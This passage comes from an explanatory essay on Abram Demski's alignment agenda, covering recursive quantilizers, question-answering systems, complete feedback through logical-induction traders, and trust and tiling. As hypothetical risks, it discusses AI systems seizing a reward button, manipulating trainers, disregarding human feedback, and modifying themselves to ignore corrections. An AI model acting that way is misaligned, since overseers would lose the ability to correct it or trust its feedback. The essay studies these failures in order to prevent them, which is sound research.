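One commenter doubted that a fixed point is worth much unless the starting point is already benign in quite a strong sense. Demski agreed that people should be skeptical of simply taking a fixed point. He wanted consistency to come from humanlike deliberation that improves step by step, and admitted that his model probably did too little of this. Jérémy and the other reviewers thought the model was too technical for a post introducing an agenda, and that feedback and process needed clearer definitions first.

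### The QAS model

*Recursive Quantilizers II* replaces the UTAA with a question-answering system (QAS). People can ask a QAS for a value function to judge other QASs, for a safe distribution of QASs, or for the answer to a problem they want solved. Demski leaves open whether q stays fixed or comes from another QAS.

The main change is that people supply the starting value function and safe distribution. The starting value function can be crude. It might turn explicit feedback into a score and ignore comments in ordinary language, because later QASs are supposed to learn to understand those. The data would include many examples of people answering questions, and labels marking QAS code or reasoning steps as good or bad.

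Demski modeled the design on work by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Iterated amplification is a way to approximate this ideal. In the amplification step, a person answers questions with the help of the current model. In the distillation step, a faster model is trained to imitate those answers, and the person uses it in the next round.

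Demski keeps distillation but replaces the person with a quantilizer:

1. Quantilize the safe distribution people provided, using the value function they provided. This gives a distribution of QASs called A₁.
2. Train a more efficient approximation of A₁, called D₁.
3. Draw two QASs from D₁, ask one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilize again to get A₂.
4. Distill A₂ into D₂, and repeat.

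Demski expected this to converge, given perfect distillation, to an equilibrium where further rounds change nothing. In the ideal version, each QAS has a judge from a separate branch of the tree rather than judging itself, so the judge can catch different mistakes.

In iterated amplification, a person decides at every stage how to use the model. Demski thought this plausibly made the system safer and easier to correct, but might limit it to problems that people know how to break down. His design lets the system improve the deliberation. If people think HCH is the ideal way to reason, the system should end up approximating HCH, and if they find a flaw in HCH, the system should be able to fix it.

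Some people asked Demski whether his proposal could simply be advice to the person in HCH. He doubted it, because a safe HCH has to avoid certain methods, such as unrestricted searches through large sets of hypotheses, and people must be able to understand every step. Such a system could not use concepts that a powerful AI had invented and no person understood. QASs could learn these concepts from large amounts of data, although safety constraints might rule them out too. Demski argued that if they did, no robustly aligned method could use the concepts, because no reasoning that people approve of would allow it, even after many rounds of improvement. This was the part of the proposal that Shah liked most. But it assumes that the rounds find all the reasoning people would approve of, which Demski had not shown.

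Shah also asked how feedback on one level would affect the others. Demski answered that a QAS has to be compact but ready for questions at any level, so the fault behind a bad third-level judgement probably affects other levels too. Correcting that judgement also provides an example of how to judge third-level judgements, which is a fourth-level skill. The fifth level then has to approve of fourth levels that would make such corrections, and so on. This provides a mechanism for sharing between levels, though how well it works depends on what the QASs share.

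### Listening to feedback while reinterpreting it

The QAS model is meant to reconcile robust listening with arbitrary reinterpretation by interpreting feedback differently at different stages. The starting value function takes all explicit feedback literally. If people see a QAS ignoring corrections and object, similar QASs will score badly in the first round, and so can QASs that fail to penalize them. Later rounds can then interpret the same feedback less literally. In Demski's view, the final result depends completely on the literal interpretation but also comes from a more careful one.

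This works best when people have given all their feedback before the first round, which is unrealistic. Shah thought it was too hard to do well, and Demski said he intended people to interact with the system during training. But a system that has already been through several rounds may be confident that people are wrong about something important and disregard their feedback. Demski therefore wanted to limit the number of rounds while the system had little human feedback, and to restart from scratch often. He admitted it would be hard to know how many rounds were too many.

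Shah argued that any system of this kind faces a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting all later feedback, but if the order doesn't matter, the system can't consistently get better at interpreting feedback.

Demski's answer was to restart training after every interaction, using all the feedback given so far. The starting value function interprets this feedback naively, which gives D₁. The QASs in D₁ then reinterpret the same feedback to help produce D₂, and so on. Earlier feedback gets no special treatment, yet the interpretation still improves from round to round. Demski said that restarting this often would be impractical, but that the scheme proved the two goals were compatible.

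Shah still thought that early feedback would determine D₁ and could lock in a bad interpretation. Demski agreed that this was true of the system in the post, but said it wasn't true of the version that restarts, where all the feedback so far determines the new D₁. They decided that they were probably misunderstanding each other and ended the discussion. Demski seems right that restarting prevents early feedback from locking in an interpretation. But every restart begins with the naive interpretation, so if people's feedback as a whole is misleading when taken literally, D₁ can still be bad. People can add corrections for the next restart to use, but only if they notice the problem.

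### Why Demski came to doubt quantilizers

The c/q bound covers one round of quantilization, but the QAS model uses many. Suppose that one in a million QASs in the starting safe distribution is catastrophic, so c = 10⁻⁶, and that q = 0.01. After the first round, the risk is at most 10⁻⁴. If the next round starts from a distribution that risky, its bound is 10⁻², and after a third round the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. One commenter compared this to evolution, where a single generation can change only so much but many generations can change with little limit.

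Demski thought there might be a way around this. If each round produces better value functions and safe distributions, later rounds should get better at detecting catastrophes and can actively avoid them. If the first round's risk is 10⁻⁴ and each later round adds half as much risk as the one before, the total stays below 2 × 10⁻⁴, however many rounds there are. Even if the added risk fell by only a tenth each round, the total would stay below 10⁻³. But the improvement has to continue, and Demski didn't know how to show that the risk would fall fast enough.

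Random choices are also more dangerous in a recursive system. An ordinary quantilizer that makes a poor choice may just take a mediocre action. In a recursive quantilizer, a poor value function can lead to the selection of a bad QAS, which then supplies the value function or safe distribution for another round. Nothing in the procedure reliably corrects the error, so the safe distribution has to put the system in the right basin of attraction almost every time, which makes it very hard to design.

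Demski also expected many wrong basins. For each QAS that fits people's feedback and leads toward their values, there should be many that fit it poorly and lead toward other, equally coherent values. If finding a good QAS means sampling from the top millionth of the safe distribution, and one QAS in 10,000 leads to a wrong basin, then c is a hundred times q and the bound is useless. Catastrophe could still be unlikely, since a good value function would rank QASs that fit the feedback poorly near the bottom. But safety would then depend heavily on the value function, which the quantilizer was meant to prevent.

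A comment under the post, apparently Demski's own, suggests two repairs. One is to sample only QASs close to the current one. Designers would then only have to assume that small changes to a good QAS are rarely catastrophic, rather than that good QASs are common among all possible neural networks. But they would need a good way to measure closeness, because a QAS could give almost the same answers as a good one but prefer a successor with the opposite values. They could also compare the successors, and the successors' successors, but each comparison would make sampling harder.

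The other repair is to continue only if the next QAS is better than all the earlier ones, perhaps in several respects, such as its answers, the safety of its reasoning and its value function. The system might also have to halve the risk of catastrophe each time, which would give the shrinking total described above. But the earlier QASs would estimate that risk, and a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

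Both repairs need a good QAS to start from. In the discussion with Shah, Demski conceded that his scheme and Christiano's might need a first system so good at judging reasoning that building it would already mean solving alignment for superhuman AI. He credited this criticism of iterated amplification to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher.

Demski also had doubts unrelated to risk. A quantilizer selects one QAS at a time, so it is a poor model of a group of experts who each understand part of the world. It also centers on optimization, which obscures how the system forms beliefs and updates them on new information. Each round rebuilds the system's idea of good reasoning using only the previous round's principles. Demski saw no guarantee that the rounds would be consistent enough with one another to avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee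 a loss. His later work used logical induction, in which beliefs come from a market of competing traders.

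## Complete feedback and the present state of the agenda

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others developed at MIRI, is a theory of how to assign probabilities to claims that a reasoner has not had time to work out. An ideal Bayesian is certain of every consequence of what it knows, including the billionth digit of π, but a real reasoner has to guess the digit until someone calculates it.

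In this theory, each claim is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on their prices. Suppose a share in "the billionth digit of π is 7" costs $0.10, and a trader with a good method for guessing digits buys ten of them for $1. If the digit is 7, the trader collects $10, and with more money it can move prices further next time. Traders with bad methods lose money and therefore influence over prices. A separate component, the deductive process, works through proofs and moves a claim's price to $1 when it proves the claim or to $0 when it refutes it.

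The market has to satisfy the logical induction criterion, under which no trader that runs in a reasonable amount of time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Prices can be wrong at any moment, but no such trader can exploit the errors forever. One of Demski's complaints about quantilizers is that they select a single QAS at a time. A market avoids this by combining many traders, each of which may understand only part of the world.

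### Inserting a trader

In 2024 Demski used this market to restate what he wanted from feedback. A system has complete feedback if the people training it can insert any trader they like. Feedback is partial if it reaches only some claims, while the system uses other claims, called "latent", to help predict them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get reward, gives partial feedback because the feedback comes only from rewards and sense data.

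Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about its reward, that it comes from doing the task and that it comes from the reward button. Throughout training, a person presses the button only when the learner does the task, and every time it does. Both hypotheses give each reward a probability of 0.99, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favors neither. If the odds were 3 to 1 in favor of the task hypothesis at the start, they are still 3 to 1 after a million rewards.

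A mistaken press is evidence for the button hypothesis. If the task hypothesis gives that press a probability of 0.01 and the button hypothesis gives it 0.99, the odds of the task hypothesis fall to 1 to 33. The two hypotheses also predict different results if the system seized the button, but testing this would not help, because seizing the button would produce reward.

With complete feedback, the trainer can object to the button hypothesis directly. If this objection counts as 100-to-1 evidence against using the hypothesis as a guide to what is good, the original odds of 3 to 1 against it become 300 to 1 without any new rewards. In the market, one trader might buy shares in "seizing the button would be good", and the trainer could add another trader that sells them. The system can still correctly believe that pressing the button produces reward.

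This might still seem incomplete, because traders bet on claims and not on each other, so each trader's wealth remains hidden. Demski answers that one trader can work out what another will do and make the opposite trades. If one trader buys ten shares at $0.40 and another sells ten at the same price, their combined trades don't affect the price.

Canceling another trader's bets can lose money. If the claim turns out to be true, the first trader gains $6 and the canceling trader loses $6. The canceling trader therefore makes money against a trader that predicts badly and loses it against one that predicts well. Malign hypotheses predict well, so canceling them would lose money, and the trainer might have to keep supplying more. Demski also suggests letting people change a trader's wealth directly, which would avoid this cost, or letting traders bet on one another's wealth.

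### Necessary but not sufficient

Demski claims that complete feedback is, in some sense, a necessary condition for safety. He explicitly denies that it is sufficient.

Demski argues that complete feedback is necessary because partial feedback always leaves some undesirable hypotheses that people cannot rule out. In reinforcement learning, these include the hypotheses behind wireheading and manipulation. He takes another example from Paul Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. If people reward answers they believe are correct, the system might learn to tell the truth or to say what a person would believe. The two policies give the same answers whenever people's beliefs are accurate.

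The argument shows that partial feedback can't remove these hypotheses, but designers might exclude them another way, such as by using a learner too limited to represent them. One commenter proposed a similar design, in which the world model is a simple probabilistic network and other components give the system its ability to act. Demski's argument is stronger for learners with rich hypothesis spaces, which he thinks can learn to behave like agents whether or not anyone wants them to.

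Complete feedback is not sufficient, because a trainer who can insert any trader still has to recognize which hypotheses are manipulative and object to them.

### Accepting correction without seeking it

Demski presents complete feedback as a weak form of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. The trainer can make any change by inserting a trader. Demski thinks the system has no incentive to avoid such changes, although he says he still needs to explain in what sense. If the system predicts that the trainer will soon say that staying still is best, it will stay still immediately. A trainer who doesn't want that can instead plan to say "stay still from now until I tell you otherwise".

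A system that acted on every prediction about future feedback might try to influence what people say. Demski therefore wants it to accept all past feedback but not necessarily trust the feedback it expects to receive. He wants people to train it to distrust feedback it would get by manipulating them. He calls feedback that deserves trust "legitimate", and the system's job includes keeping feedback legitimate.

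A trader could still benefit from manipulation if it starts out rich and buys a set of claims that lead the system to influence the trainer, who then gives feedback in favor of the same claims. The trader gets richer and can do this again. Demski treats this as a problem of inner optimizers, separate from corrigibility, and expects the trainer to give feedback against such traders. He sees an advantage over reinforcement learning in that hypotheses compete for different kinds of approval, rather than all having the same incentive to get reward.

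### The judge as a rich trader

In a follow-up, Demski explained the view of evidence behind complete feedback. In classical Bayesianism, the agent supplies predictions as probabilities, and the environment supplies evidence as observations. Demski argues that predictions and evidence can be the same kind of object, which he calls a judgement.

A betting market normally has a judge who decides which bets pay out. Demski replaces the judge with a very rich trader. Suppose someone buys a share in a claim for $0.30. If the claim is true, the rich trader offers $1 for every share, so the buyer gains $0.70. Anyone who sold a promise to deliver a share later must buy one for $1 to keep that promise. If the claim is false, the rich trader sells shares at any price above zero, which makes them worthless.

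A judge in this form doesn't have to be absolute. It might push the price only to $0.80, or have just $50 to spend, and these two limits can vary separately. An ordinary trade can also be both a prediction and evidence. If Alice buys a stock for $10, she is predicting that its price will rise, and her purchase is evidence about whether earlier prices were right. If she later sells it to Bob for $15, that sale is evidence that her prediction was right.

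Demski places traders on a range from collector to investor. A collector buys claims for some value it sees in them, whatever their market price, while an investor tries to predict prices and make a profit. The deductive process is a pure collector. An "Occam trader", which buys claims in proportion to how simple they are, is also near the collector end. It makes money if simple claims tend to turn out true, but the deductive process will never settle some of its purchases. Where a trader falls depends partly on how an observer chooses to interpret it, and Demski expects that a mathematical theory of the distinction would need this choice as an input.

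This gives Demski a way to meet his earlier demand that no feedback be final. In the earlier example, a teacher's verdicts get worse right before lunch. If a trader with limited money represents those verdicts, and other traders keep profiting by betting against it, it loses influence. Its later verdicts then count for less, so the learner doesn't have to outweigh each one separately. But this depends on which other traders gain influence, and they may be wrong rather than the teacher.

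A trader with unlimited money, however, is effectively a gold standard. Demski thinks the deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses a verdict, so it only moves money from traders who bet against its final verdicts to traders who bet on them. An Occam trader that keeps a claim's price at $0.05 or more could also be safe by itself. But if both have unlimited money and the deductive process refutes the claim, the deductive process will sell shares for $0.01 while the Occam trader still buys them for $0.05. A third trader can then make $0.04 a share without limit.

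A similar choice arises over how much money to give the trainer's own traders. Unlimited money would make human feedback final again, but other traders could outbid them if their money were limited. Setting their budget therefore involves the same tension between robust listening and arbitrary reinterpretation as in the QAS model.

Demski connects this to current language models, for which reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and somewhat less well in programming, where developers have good feedback. On less clear-cut questions, the feedback on an answer may be no more reliable than the reasoning that produced it. He suggests training systems to treat each argument as a judgement, which provides evidence but should also be weighed against other evidence. He had no specific training method for this in the follow-up.

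Demski also sees logical induction as a model of how philosophy works. An intuition counts as evidence against a theory, but people may revise the intuition in light of other intuitions or stronger evidence. A commenter objected that philosophy, unlike mathematics, has no proofs to anchor its conclusions, only the intuitions people started with. People with different intuitions would then reach different conclusions, even in fields that seem to have objective answers, such as decision theory. This is a weakness of the approach. Demski can accept some disagreement about human values because he had already denied that they have a ground truth, but that denial does not extend to every philosophical question.

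### Beliefs and desires

The first commenter on complete feedback asked for the mathematics, specifically how inserting a trader is a way to give feedback and whether ordinary reinforcement learning can be described in these terms. Demski agreed that the explanation was inadequate. He had written it as a quick private message before deciding to publish it, and he thought the idea deserved a better write-up.

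Another commenter thought the proposal confused beliefs with desires, since logical induction concerns beliefs and corrigibility concerns desires. Being able to make an AI believe that the sky is green would be an odd example of corrigibility. People can also find a plan desirable but implausible, or the reverse, and the commenter thought brains keep beliefs and desires separate for good reasons.

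Demski replied that logical induction can handle uncertain quantities of any kind, including ones that represent desires. He also doubted that a system limited to beliefs would avoid the problem. Predictions can affect the world when people read them, and users can turn a predictor into something like an agent by asking it the right questions. For example, someone could ask a powerful predictor what they are doing now, assuming they will soon own a death ray, and then do what it predicts.

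They agreed that accuracy alone doesn't determine what a system should predict about itself. If a system does whatever it expects to do, it will be right whether it expects to stand up or stay seated, so something else has to choose between the predictions. The commenter thought that in people a separate system does this by evaluating expectations as good or bad, so changing the market's expectations would be more like changing a habit than a desire.

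Demski answered with an imaginary conversation about a program that learns to solve mazes. The program stores the expected value of each action, which is technically a prediction, but it also uses those numbers to decide where to go. He didn't think it was misleading to say that such numbers can represent values, and he suspected that he and the commenter did not really disagree.

This reply doesn't answer the commenter's other objection, that if a system constantly changes to reduce some loss while people make edits that increase it, training might find a way around the edits. For instance, if people made a system believe something false about bioweapons, learning from accurate data would push it back toward the truth. The maze program doesn't have this problem because only reward updates its values. The commenter didn't object to feedback that only chooses between predictions that would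 each come true, such as standing and sitting.

The thread ends there, without a reply from Demski. The objection matters because the canceling trader loses money whenever it opposes a trader that is right about the facts. Objecting to "seizing the button would be good" avoids this problem, as long as the market keeps that claim separate from "seizing the button would produce reward". But to use the second claim to discredit the first, a trainer needs a way to settle claims about what is good that doesn't depend on predicting observations.

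### Reference and meaning

A system that reinterprets feedback also needs an account of what words and thoughts refer to. *Pointing at Normativity*, Demski's ten-post sequence on the agenda, includes four posts on this subject: *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, *Signalling & Simulacra*, *Teleosemantics!* and *Meaning & Agency*. The pointers problem is how to make a machine's goal refer to the things people care about, when those things are part of people's models of the world and the machine may model the world differently. Teleosemantics explains meaning by purpose. On this view, a map represents a territory because some process shaped the map to fit the territory.

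In discussing complete feedback, Demski used this idea to describe a system with only beliefs. No part of it, including its hypotheses, would optimize for anything but accuracy. It would revise its beliefs to fit the world without trying to make the world fit them, so it would have to ignore the effects of its own predictions. Demski thought such a system would be relatively safe but didn't endorse the design. If people trusted it widely, its predictions could become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He would rather have it tell people when several predictions could each come true, and leave important choices to them.

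### Two open questions

Demski left two technical questions about complete feedback open. One is how well such a system can be proved to learn. The regret bounds for Solomonoff induction cover only observations, but with complete feedback people can comment on anything in the system, so the guarantees would have to cover everything in it. He thinks a modified version of the logical induction criterion will work.

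The other is whether one system can avoid two bad incentives at once. If it doesn't count manipulated feedback as corrupt, it may have a reason to manipulate people. If it does, it may have a reason to modify itself to ignore future feedback it considers corrupt. That would be disastrous if it were wrong about which feedback was corrupt, because people could no longer correct the mistake.

### From feedback to trust

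The second question is close to Demski's main line of research since then. *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes the tiling problem, which is to determine when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve a given property. A property "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have it will not choose any modification that removes it. Demski treats this mainly as a question of trust, since an agent that trusts its future self has less reason to change it. He lists corrigibility as one application, where the question is whether an AI would choose to interfere with human decisions.

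Several parts of the plan continue the normativity agenda. Demski wants to model an AI that helps people who are unsure of their values, whereas a standard model of value learning assumes that people know theirs. He suspects this will lead to a clear solution to corrigibility. He also wants to extend logical induction so that traders can have values as well as beliefs. Despite his doubts about recursive quantilizers, he calls mild optimization of imperfect values a critical safety tool and hopes to find a version that tiles.

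One commenter asked whether it would be easier to keep some meta-level of the learning algorithm fixed while allowing the AI to become very powerful. Demski asked how anyone could be confident that such a system would not improve itself fully anyway. He argued that designers who don't understand the algorithm a system has learned can't rule out inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. He added that proving what the system would eventually converge to wouldn't be enough, because interesting learning systems would take too long to converge.

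*Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports progress on the trust research. Demski's paper *Understanding Trust*, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. He also hopes that condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, could help define notions like corrigibility in a way that survives changes in how a system describes the world.

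According to his more recent profile at MATS, a research mentoring program, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He uses two logical inductors, one for human scientific and philosophical progress and one for AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. He still uses the market from his work on complete feedback, but asks a different question about it.

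The January 2026 update does not mention complete feedback, and no implementation of the idea or proof of the guarantees Demski wanted has been found. In more speculative work at MATS, he tries to guess what practical advice his theory might eventually give, in order to suggest machine-learning experiments that people could run sooner. By the time of the update, he had written up some of these ideas and found someone interested in trying them.
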